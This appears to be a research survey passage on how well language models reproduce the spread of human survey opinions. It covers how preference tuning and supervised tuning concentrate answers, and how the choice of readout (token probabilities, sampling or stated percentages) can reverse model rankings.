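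| How the prompt names the group | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an earlier survey question | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Short self-description | 0.193 | 0.183 | 0.162 | 0.143 |
| Instruction to answer as a member | 0.195 | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.209 |

Five of the twelve results are worse than the uniform score, which Suh and colleagues call an upper bound. With the best prompt, Llama 2 7B closes only 3% of the gap between an even split and the human floor, and Llama 3 70B closes 27%. Training on survey answers can close about half of the gap. After the team trained the same models on other surveys, the distance scores fell to between 0.094 and 0.106.

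Llama 2 7B also shows the group pattern described above. Among ideological groups, it was closest to moderates (0.151) and furthest from people who call themselves very conservative (0.208). Changing the education level named in the prompt did not shift the model's answers toward those of people at that level, so it wasn't using knowledge of each group.

Not all base models just answer evenly. The ones Grief-Albert and colleagues tested preserved most of the real differences between groups, whereas a model that answers evenly would preserve none. The models they tested are newer and answered in free text, and either difference could matter.

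Even when a prompt states the distribution outright, base models can match it slightly worse than a program that always answers evenly. The KAIST paper *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested three base models by asking them to draw answers from five stated distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B. The models' average total variation distances from the targets were 0.19, 0.20 and 0.20, and their tuned versions did much worse, at 0.34 to 0.54. Two of the five targets were even splits, and always answering evenly would have averaged 0.18. The base models did use the instructions to some extent. On the 70/30 target they missed by 0.03 to 0.15, while an even answer misses by 0.20. They lost that advantage on the even targets, where their answers were uneven.

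Suh and colleagues also report that prompting a base model gave the wrong modal answer 72.7% of the time, which is close to guessing on a four-option question. Modular Pluralism, a system that combines several specially trained models and uses an instruction-tuned model to produce the final answer, was wrong 55.6% of the time. But its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, worse than that of any base model and prompt in the table. The ranking therefore reverses on the same questions, although the base model's distance was barely better than that of an even split. Because this compares a single model with a larger system, it does not isolate the effect of tuning.

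Little of the base models' lead therefore remains after comparison with an even split, and how much remains depends on model size. Small base models do about as well as an even split, and a poor prompt can make them do worse. Larger ones keep a real but modest advantage, both on OpinionQA and on other datasets. Across the 20 datasets in *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), the best base models had an average total variation distance of 0.283, compared with 0.348 for an even split.

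## Why does preference tuning concentrate a model's answers?

Preference tuning pushes a model toward whichever answer raters prefer, and a common setting turns a small majority among the raters into near-certainty in the model. A tuned model can therefore keep the right top answer while losing the spread of answers. This probably explains only part of the loss. In two studies that measured models after each stage of tuning, most of the loss happened earlier, while the models were learning from example responses.

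Developers call this earlier stage supervised tuning. In the preference training that follows, they fit a reward model (a program that scores responses) to raters' choices between pairs of responses. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

### How 60% becomes 99%

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and 60% of raters prefer A. The usual way to fit the reward model assumes that the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are related to the raters' choices by

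$$P(\text{a rater prefers }A)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} .$$

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. It gives 60% when $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$ equals 60/40, or 1.5, which means a gap of $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41.

If the developer then trained the model only to earn the highest average reward, the model would always answer A, because an average of two scores is highest when all the weight is on the larger one. Even a 51/49 split among raters would have this result, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The model's answer distribution $M$ should then maximize

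$$\sum_i M(i)\,r(i)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,M_{\text{ref}}) ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and the Kullback–Leibler divergence uses natural logarithms. This problem has an exact solution, which is easiest to read as odds:

$$\frac{M(A)}{M(B)}=\frac{M_{\text{ref}}(A)}{M_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right) .$$

Preference training multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on the reward gap and the penalty. In the example, the factor is $1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is 1.5 when $\beta=1$ and about 58 when $\beta=0.1$. The table shows the result for three reference models.

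| Reference model (A/B) | $\beta$ | After preference training (A/B) | Total variation distance from 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 60/40 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 1 | 69/31 | 0.09 |
| 60/40 | 0.1 | 99/1 | 0.39 |
| 30/70 | 1 | 39/61 | 0.21 |
| 30/70 | 0.1 | 96/4 | 0.36 |

The trained model matches the raters' split only in the first row. In the second, the reference model already had that split, so training in effect counts the raters' preference twice. In the third, the weak penalty lets the model choose A 99% of the time. Majority agreement is the same in all three rows because A is always the top answer, but the distance from the raters' split ranges from 0 to 0.39.

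The last two rows show a ranking reversal between two models that differ only in penalty strength. Both start from the same reference model and learn from the same raters. The model with the strong penalty still favors the minority answer, but it is closer to the raters' split than the model with the weak penalty, which favors the majority answer. Tuning can therefore help and hurt at once, and SimBench uses mediation analysis to try to separate the two effects in real models.

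A $\beta$ of 0.1 is realistic. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) uses it in a training run with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the preference pairs without a separate reward model but is designed to reach the same solution.

The formula describes where training would end if the model could represent any distribution and the developer trained it to the optimum, which real training runs don't do. Also, unlike survey respondents, raters judge which response is better, and may reward clear writing or tact as much as the opinion itself. If 60% of raters prefer a response expressing a view that only 45% of the public holds, a weak penalty concentrates the model's answers on that minority view, and the model does badly on both scores.

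### Preference collapse and a proposed fix

Xiao and colleagues focused mainly on the other term in the formula, the reference model's odds. Suppose the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly and $\beta$ is 1. If the reference model gives A a probability of only 1% and 60% of raters prefer A, the trained model gives A about 1.5%, so the majority's preference has almost no effect. They call it preference collapse when one side's preference practically vanishes from the model in this way. They also show that replacing the Kullback–Leibler penalty with others from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias.

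To test whether reference models are that lopsided, the team generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities. Very often, one response had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be the reason, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer response is usually far less probable than a shorter one. This matters less for a survey question with one-letter answers, where every option has the same length.

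Their proposed fix, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus for entropy. The model now maximizes

$$\sum_i M(i)\,\big[r(i)-\ln M(i)\big] .$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so $r(i)-\ln M(i)$ must be the same for every answer. $M(i)$ is therefore proportional to $e^{r(i)}$, the same formula used to fit the rewards to the raters. So if 60% of raters prefer A, the model answers A 60% of the time. The entropy bonus has the same effect as the standard penalty with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference model, as in the first row of the table.

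Nearly all the strings of text a language model could produce are nonsense, so an entropy bonus over all of them rewards nonsense too. With the plain version of the method, OPT-1.3B's perplexity (a measure of how improbable its own text is, token by token) rose from about 7 to 2,344, and one Llama-2-7B response degenerated into repeating the word "thank". Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keep a standard penalty for the rest.

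This conditional version brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's preferences and the reward model's, measured within pairs of responses, fell from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B ($\beta=1$) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B ($\beta=0.1$). But Llama-2-7B's responses more than doubled in average length, and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, an odd result for a method meant to encourage variety. The experiment also compares models with a reward model rather than with people's answers to opinion questions, so it has neither a majority agreement score nor a distributional score in the sense used here.

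### Tuning adds preferences of its own

Samar Ansari's number-picking experiment in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* shows what tuning does when no answer is better than another. Ansari calculated each model's distribution exactly, by adding up the probabilities of the ways a model might write each number and then stop, so the concentration can't be sampling noise. Decoding settings explain little of it. Keeping only the most likely answers that together make up 95% of the probability, as many services do, added a median of 0.035 to the total variation distance from an even split.

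Tuning seems to bring in preferences from its own training data and concentrate answers on them, rather than only amplifying what the base model already favored. The base model's favorite number remained the favorite after tuning in only 3 of the 15 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B's favorite changed from 25 to 14, and Gemma-3-1B's from 30 to 15. Tuned models also avoided round numbers. When picking from 1 to 100, the typical base model chose multiples of 10 about 92% as often as uniform random choice would, while the typical tuned model almost never chose them. The experiment compares models only before and after tuning, so it can't show which stage of tuning is responsible.

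### Most of the spread goes at the supervised stage

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compares four versions of one model at successive stages of training. The first is the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. The other three are checkpoints of Tulu 3, which its developers built from that base by supervised tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version predicted 10,000 answers to six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries. The prompt described one respondent's age, country, religion and general outlook in about 60 words, and the model replied with a number on the answer scale.

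In the table, "spread kept" is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the respondents, so 1 is ideal. Accuracy is the share of respondents whose own answer the model got right.

| Stage | Spread kept | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.22 | 50.3% | 0.52 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% | 0.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.64 | 49.7% | 0.69 |
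| Reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% | 0.69 |

Supervised tuning removed about half of the spread and raised accuracy by 0.9 points. The later stages changed little, though DPO restored a little of the spread. The base model's answers were too varied, but it had the smallest Wasserstein distance of the 16 models in the study, although its 95% interval (0.42 to 0.66) overlaps that of the supervised model (0.55 to 0.87).

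The base and supervised models swap ranks between the accuracy and distance columns, but this is not quite a documented reversal, because accuracy here means matching individuals, which differs from majority agreement. A program that always gave each question's most common answer would score 52.6% on accuracy, above all four models. The DPO model is also worse than the base model in both columns.

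How Ziaei collected the answers also affects the measured spread. Each model gave only its most likely answer for each described person, so the spread comes entirely from differences between the descriptions. A model that favored the same answer 55/45 for every person would look completely concentrated. Ziaei checked whether sampling at higher temperatures restored the spread, but only in two models with further training on survey answers. In the larger one, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the answers and increased the spread from 0.50 to 0.51.

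One of Ziaei's other experiments comes close to a direct test of the reward argument. Reinforcement learning rewarded Qwen 3.5 9B for each answer according to how many people in the same country had given it. This reward is highest when the model gives the most popular answer every time, rather than when it matches the distribution. The spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21, while accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%. The Wasserstein distance also improved, from 1.01 to 0.84, because the original answers were so far off that a narrow distribution in roughly the right place scored better than a wide one in the wrong place.

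The supervised stage also caused most of the loss of diversity in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. This captures variety in text, not spread of opinion, but the Olmo 3 release includes a checkpoint for every stage, so the change at each one can be tracked separately. The table gives each change as a share of the base model's diversity.

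| Olmo 3 version | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the timing of the diversity loss to the training data. The supervised examples for Think came from two other models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. The comparison isn't clean, because Instruct's supervised training started from the Think model after Think had finished its own, and the wider data recovered some of the diversity Think had lost. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think ended up with 78% less diversity than the base model.

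In theory, RL-Zero should have converged on a single answer, because its training maximized reward with no penalty. It didn't, probably because the rewards mostly check whether a response is correct or follows the instructions, so many different responses earn the maximum reward. Training also stops well short of the optimum. Reward training narrows a model's opinions only if the rewards favor one opinion over another.

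*Value Drifts* (2025) traced the stances models took on value questions during tuning and found that supervised tuning set them. Preference training on widely used datasets then changed those stances little, because the preferred and rejected responses expressed similar values. In the formula, this means a reward gap near zero and a factor near 1. When the researchers built preference data with a wide gap in values, preference training did override the earlier stances.

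Supervised tuning involves no reward, but it can also concentrate a model's answers because the model learns to reproduce how often each answer appears in its examples. If nearly all the example responses to a kind of question take the same position, the model's responses will too, and preference tuning then starts from a reference model that already favors that position. Examples with more varied answers should therefore preserve the spread, and the experiments with Spectrum Tuning support this.

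### Training for spread

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues used supervised training on a deliberately varied collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, judgments on which people differ, and random draws from numerical distributions. A typical training example is a short description followed by a series of one person's answers in random order. The loss is computed only on the answers. To predict the first answer well, the model has to match the distribution of people's answers, while to predict later ones it has to adjust to that particular person.

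The team trained the base versions of three models this way for one pass through the data, then tested them on tasks from sources not used in training. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence (not the distance) between the models' and people's answers to 1,000 GlobalOpinionQA questions.

| Model | Base | Standard tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
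| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost one. The standard tuned models did worse than the base models in 20 of the 21. Spectrum Tuning's gain is modest, and without a uniform baseline it's hard to tell how much of it comes from knowledge of opinion. The Spectrum-tuned models are easier to use, though, because they put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for the base models. The distribution tests don't measure majority agreement, so we can't tell from them whether the models' top answers improved along with their distribution scores.

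A further experiment suggests that the concentration isn't permanent. Standard tuned models had an average divergence of 0.228 over the seven datasets. The same training that the team had applied to base models reduced this to 0.069, matching the result from base models. Some knowledge of the spread may also survive tuning, since tuned models can often describe a distribution that they fail to sample from.

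Sorensen and colleagues also tested how well models adjust to examples in the prompt, which they call in-context steerability. A model might see several of one person's survey answers and have to predict the next. Standard tuning made accuracy significantly worse in 35 of 76 comparisons with the base model and better in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what tuning trains for. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, the tuned models matched or beat the base models in 21 of 24 comparisons, so they could still learn from examples in general.

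Tuning did little of this damage to the model's top answers for individual World Values Survey respondents. Given up to 21 examples, the base Gemma predicted a person's answer correctly 42.1% of the time and the tuned one 40.4%. But the average loss, which rises sharply when a model gives the actual answer a low probability, was 1.50 for the base model and 4.10 for the tuned one. The tuned model was wrong about as often as the base model but far more confident in its wrong answers. Spectrum Tuning reduced the loss to 1.36, with an accuracy of 42.6%.

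Spectrum-tuned models do about as well as base models on general capability tests, so they mostly do worse than standard tuned models. In a test with open-ended chat prompts, they often ignored explicit requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for giving one good answer and for representing a range of answers, or a way to combine the two when generating text.

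## How does the method of reading out answers change the ranking?

Changing the readout method can reverse a ranking of models. When researchers read token probabilities or collect single answers, the most capable tuned models often look furthest from people, because they concentrate on one answer. When researchers ask the same models what percentage of people would choose each option, those models usually score best. The readout has much less effect on majority agreement, which compares a model's top answer with people's, so it can also determine whether majority agreement and a distributional score rank models differently.

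### Three ways to get a distribution

The first method, used in OpinionQA, takes the model's next-token probability for each answer letter. This assumes that the model's uncertainty about its next token corresponds to disagreement among people. It also requires access to these probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

The second method is sampling, where the researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers. If each answer is a single letter and the temperature is 1, the counts approach the token probabilities as the number of calls grows. Repeated sampling therefore relies on the same assumption as the first method and adds noise. With five draws from an exact 50/50 split, the estimated share of each answer would be off by 0.19 on average. In one common variant, each call describes a different person, and the counts cover the whole simulated population.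 In another, the model writes a sequence of answers, such as 30 letters, in a single response. Each letter then depends on the ones before it, so the model can follow a run of As with some Bs.

The third method prompts the model for a percentage for each option, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". It relies on the model's ability to estimate how people answer, but doesn't require the model's own answers to vary.

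Weaker models often can't follow instructions to answer with a sequence or with percentages. In tests by Meister and colleagues, Llama 2 7B followed the sequence format 10% of the time and the percentage format 52% of the time. This makes it hard to compare base and tuned models fairly. SimBench, for instance, uses token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones, so the two groups differ in readout as well as training.

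### One benchmark, opposite rankings

Meister and colleagues first ran a test that required no knowledge of opinion. They told GPT-4 to simulate a coin that lands heads with a given probability, so the token for heads should have had that same probability. GPT-4's token probabilities were far from the given values, but it came much closer when it wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or reported percentages. A poor score from token probabilities therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information.

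They then asked five tuned models to answer for particular groups, using questions from three sources:

- 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, with answers from Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and White Americans
- 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagree strongly
- NYT Book Opinions, a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235, on a four-step scale

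The books were included to test opinions that aren't directly about politics or culture. Some prompts named only the group, while others also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table shows the total variation distance from the human distribution, averaged over both kinds of prompt and all three datasets. Anthropic's service doesn't return token probabilities, so the Claude models have no scores in the first two columns.

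| Model | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature-scaled | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Claude Haiku | – | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Claude Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

GPT-3.5 is closest to people when measured by token probabilities, followed by Llama 3 and then GPT-4. The order of these three reverses when measured by stated percentages, although the models, questions and people are the same. Claude Opus ranks first of the five models by stated percentages but fourth by sequences.

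When the prompt only names the group, the three-model reversal appears separately on OpinionQA and on GlobalOpinionQA. It doesn't appear on the book ratings, where GPT-3.5 is the closest of the three by both readouts.

The uniform baseline, an even split across the answer options, scores 0.363, which beats all three results from raw token probabilities. Stated percentages beat this baseline by a clear margin overall, but not on every subject. On the book ratings the baseline scores 0.223, and no model beat that with any readout when the prompt only named the group. The advantage of stated percentages therefore comes mostly from political and cultural questions.

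The benchmark doesn't report majority agreement, so its reversal is between two versions of a distributional score. But temperature scaling shows especially clearly how majority agreement differs from distributional scores. Santurkar and colleagues used the same operation to sharpen human opinions, but here it flattens the model's distribution. Meister and colleagues chose a temperature for each dataset and type of prompt to bring each model as close as possible to the human answers. This halved GPT-4's distance from those answers and moved it from last to first among the three models. Temperature scaling never changes which answer is most likely, so GPT-4's majority agreement can't have changed.

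The scaled results probably also understate what this method can do. A high enough temperature makes any distribution without zeros almost uniform, so the best temperature should never do noticeably worse than the uniform baseline. Yet Llama 3 scored 0.469 after scaling, much worse than the baseline's 0.363. Either some options had zero probability, which no temperature can change, or the search for the best temperature stopped too early.

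A program that always gives the most common human answer would be another useful comparison because it has perfect majority agreement. However, the paper's distance for this program is unreliable. It is 0.712 in a table and 0.707 in the text, and 0.700 on the book ratings alone. The book ratings have four options and an even-split distance of 0.223, so the most common answer must have an average share between 32% and 47%. Always giving that answer would therefore produce a distance between 0.53 and 0.68, which is below the reported 0.700.

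### The gap between describing and sampling

Meister and colleagues call the difference between a model's sequences and its stated percentages the knowledge-to-simulation gap. If $\text{TV}_{\text{seq}}$ and $\text{TV}_{\text{stated}}$ are the average distances for the two readouts, then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{TV}_{\text{seq}}}{\text{TV}_{\text{stated}}}-1 .$$

The gap between the sampling and stated-percentage scores is 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, 35% for Llama 3 and 44% for Claude Opus. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap because its stated percentages are the worst of the five, so a small gap isn't a sign of quality. Part of every gap is unavoidable, because thirty perfect draws from the human distribution would still miss it by 0.115 on average, while exact stated percentages would have no error.

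Sampling one answer at a time produces much larger errors. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, researchers at KAIST asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A every time, and when they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time.

Raising the temperature within the allowed range can't fix this. The natural log probabilities of A and B differed by 14.75, which means odds of about 2.5 million to one. A 70/30 split has odds of 2.33 to one, a log difference of 0.85, so restoring it would take a temperature of 14.75/0.85, or about 17. OpenAI's service allows at most 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,600 to one. The instruction made the concentration worse. Without it, the difference was only 6.5.

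The team tried eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including examples, warnings about the bias and step-by-step reasoning. The average distance across five target distributions never fell below 0.43. One prompt told the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 meant A, but the model picked only numbers between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

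Asking for a list of 20 answers or for percentages reduced the average distance to 0.03. Across repeated calls, the model wrote the list items in almost the same order, which independent draws wouldn't do, and for a balanced coin it tended to alternate heads and tails. A sequence like this is therefore closer to a description written out item by item than to a random sample, which helps explain why sequences score so much better than raw token probabilities in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues.

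### What tuning changes

The same paper tested whether tuning causes the sampling failure by scaling the changes that tuning makes to a model's weights. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ are the weights before and after tuning, the researchers built models with weights

$$\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}) .$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 pushes the change further than the developer did. Every version got the same prompt, so only the weights differed. The table shows the average distance from the five stated targets.

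| Model pair | $\alpha=0$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to supervised tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The error grows with the size of the change, apart from a negligible dip in OLMo-2 at the start. Over the whole range, the probability of Qwen2.5's most likely answer rises from 0.59 to 0.95. More training alone doesn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the same base model and was pretrained much further, had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the tuned one.

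In OLMo-2, supervised tuning added 0.085 to the base model's distance, DPO added another 0.090 and reinforcement learning 0.031. Supervised tuning therefore caused less than half of the increase, whereas it caused most of the loss in the studies of Llama and Olmo 3 described earlier.

The choice of readout can also reverse the order of a base model and its tuned version. When models answered once per call, the base versions came closer to the five targets than the tuned versions. But when Llama 3.1 8B wrote lists of 20 answers, the tuned version was slightly closer, at a distance of about 0.06 compared with 0.08 for the base version. Tuning made the model worse at sampling from a distribution but not at writing one out. The prompt included the targets, however, so the experiment doesn't measure how well models know people's opinions.

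The KAIST team tested this with GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions. GPT-4o's total variation distance from the Pew answers was 0.46 when it answered each question as 100 different people, and 0.22 when it stated the percentages in a single call. In repeated tests, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer in all 50 calls. Drawing those people from the respondents who had answered each question didn't help, as the distance was 0.48.

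The ranking of three smaller tuned models also changed on these questions. With simulated respondents, Llama 3.1 8B came first (0.436), followed by Qwen3-8B (0.465) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.525). With stated percentages, Llama came last (0.293), behind Qwen3 (0.240) and Qwen2.5 (0.241). The stated-percentage comparison is less reliable because Llama and Qwen2.5 did not give a usable distribution for some questions.

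Newer models differ in how badly their sampled answers miss a target distribution. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave its most frequent answer, 73, in only 11% of calls. When the target was a 70/30 split, GPT-5.4 gave its most frequent answer 77% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. When the models answered with lists, both matched every target almost exactly. A ranking based on sampled answers would therefore favor GPT-5.4, while a ranking based on such descriptions would barely separate the two.

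### The same pattern in other surveys

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, found a similar reversal with questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. The table gives OpinionQA's Wasserstein similarity metric as a percentage, where higher scores are better, averaged over the three surveys for prompts that named no group. The last two columns show scores after a correction described below.

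| Model | Five sampled answers | Stated percentages | Five sampled answers, corrected | Stated percentages, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 71.6 | 70.6 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 69.1 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| Mistral Large | 63.8 | 82.4 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 61.0 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 84.3 |

OLMo-2, by far the smallest model, ranks first by sampled answers and last by stated percentages. The other four models also reverse order, except that Claude stays ahead of Qwen. Even a good sampler would score low on sampled answers, though, because the team drew only five answers and used a temperature of 0.7, which concentrates the answers further.

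For the correction, the team trained a regression on some of the survey questions to convert the share a model gives an option into the share of people who chose it, then applied it to other questions. Afterward, the best and worst models were less than 3 points apart on either readout, compared with about 15 to 17 points before. But the models may not be equally informed. If a model's shares carry no information, a regression will predict roughly the average share for every option, which is close to an even split. Without the score of an even split for comparison, it's hard to know how much of the improvement comes from flattening the answers.

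The wording of the request matters even when a model gives only one answer. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country. In one condition the model answered as if it were a person from the country, and in another it predicted how such a person would answer. The table gives the distance between the models' answers and the country's actual distribution.

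| Model | Answering as a person | Predicting a person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 0.283 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

When the prompt asks for a forecast instead of role play, GPT-5.4 moves from last to first and Claude from first to last, mainly because forecasting improves GPT-5.4's score a lot and Claude's not at all. The two conditions differ only in framing, so a model's closeness to a country depends partly on how the prompt is framed. The differences between models are small, and the models refused different questions. Gemini gave usable answers to 79% of the prediction prompts and GPT-5.4 to 97%.

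These distances also compare a single answer with a whole distribution, so no model could score 0 on a question people disagree on. On an ordered scale, a model gets the smallest distance by choosing the country's median answer, and it gets no credit for predicting how widely opinions spread.

### When the two scores agree and when they don't

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares two ways of reading out a model's answers on US and international surveys. The models received a description of a real respondent and either chose one answer or gave a probability for each option. The paper reports accuracy, which is the share of respondents whose own answer matched the model's top answer, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of all the model's answers and all the human answers, where lower is better. The table covers 10 questions from the General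 Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Model | Accuracy, single answers | Divergence, single answers | Accuracy, stated percentages | Divergence, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 0.090 | 58.3% | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 0.072 | 58.2% | 0.016 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 0.082 | 58.9% | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 0.056 | 50.9% | 0.023 |

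When models give single answers, Llama 3.1 8B has the worst accuracy and the best divergence, while Claude Haiku has the best accuracy and the worst divergence. When models state percentages, Llama 3.1 8B is last on both measures. The readout method therefore determines whether the two scores disagree, though accuracy changes little. The evidence is limited because accuracy here is measured against individual respondents rather than the modal answer, and because Llama 3.1 8B gave an unusually high number of unusable responses when asked for percentages.

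On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, Llama 3.1 8B again had the smallest divergence with single answers (0.232) and the largest with stated percentages (0.130). But 85% of its stated distributions were unusable, so the stated-percentage result is very weak evidence.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, provide a comparison closer to majority agreement. They asked three tuned models to answer World Values Survey questions for each of 66 countries and regions. They scored the models' top answers by "soft accuracy", which gives 1 for the most common human answer and partial credit for answers near it on the scale. They also calculated the Wasserstein similarity between the models' and humans' whole answer distributions. Higher is better for both.

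| Model | Similarity, token probabilities | Top answer, token probabilities | Similarity, stated percentages | Top answer, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.804 | 0.813 | 0.865 | 0.791 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.779 | 0.748 | 0.843 | 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.765 | 0.799 | 0.875 | 0.809 |

When answers are read from token probabilities, Qwen2.5 has better top answers than OLMo but matches the spread of people's answers less well. This is almost a documented ranking reversal, but the top answers are scored by soft accuracy, which gives credit for near misses. When the models state percentages instead, both scores rank the three models in the same order, with Qwen2.5 first. Qwen2.5 has the most concentrated token probabilities of the three. When the prompt named no country, its average entropy was 0.17, compared with 0.42 for OLMo and 0.77 for people, on a scale where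 an even split scores 1.

Having models state percentages improves the similarity scores by 0.06 to 0.11, but changes the quality of their top answers by about 0.02 or less, with two models improving and the third getting worse. Switching between these readouts therefore mostly changes the spread of answers, which majority agreement ignores.

### Knowledge about people or the model's own opinions?

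A serious objection to using stated percentages at all is that they describe the model's estimate of a population, which can differ from its own answers. A model that estimates that 60% of Americans favor a policy might itself answer no to the same question. Liu and colleagues call the stated percentages the model's "knowledge distribution" and its token probabilities the "behavior distribution". When the prompt named a country, the two had different top answers on 37% of the World Values Survey questions. A model can therefore score well on stated percentages even if it would give a different top answer when asked directly.

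Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Estimating survey results requires accurate knowledge of people, and the KAIST team recommends stated percentages for that use. Meister and colleagues suggest that researchers who need individual simulated answers could have the model state a distribution and then draw from it with an ordinary random number generator. But a chatbot's users see its answers, not its estimates of public opinion, so token probabilities or sampled answers are more relevant to claims about which opinions users encounter.

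Token probabilities aren't a clean measure of opinion either. GPT-4o put nearly all its probability on A even when the prompt told it to answer B 30% of the time, so a 99/1 split on a survey question doesn't show that the model is 99% committed to one side. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the order of the options can also change the result. These problems weaken the case for treating the spread of token probabilities as an opinion, but they don't show that the percentages a model states are one.

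A model's stated percentages can also improve without any change in how it answers for itself. *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* describes a system that looks up related World Values Survey questions and their real answers before it predicts a country's distribution. This reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its predictions and the true distribution, as better forecasting would, but it isn't evidence about the model's own views.

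The models' knowledge of opinion distributions is also not always good. When Meister and colleagues had crowd workers estimate the same kinds of distribution, the workers' average distance on OpinionQA and the book ratings was 0.250, not much worse than GPT-4's 0.204. The researchers point out that nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses about one another.

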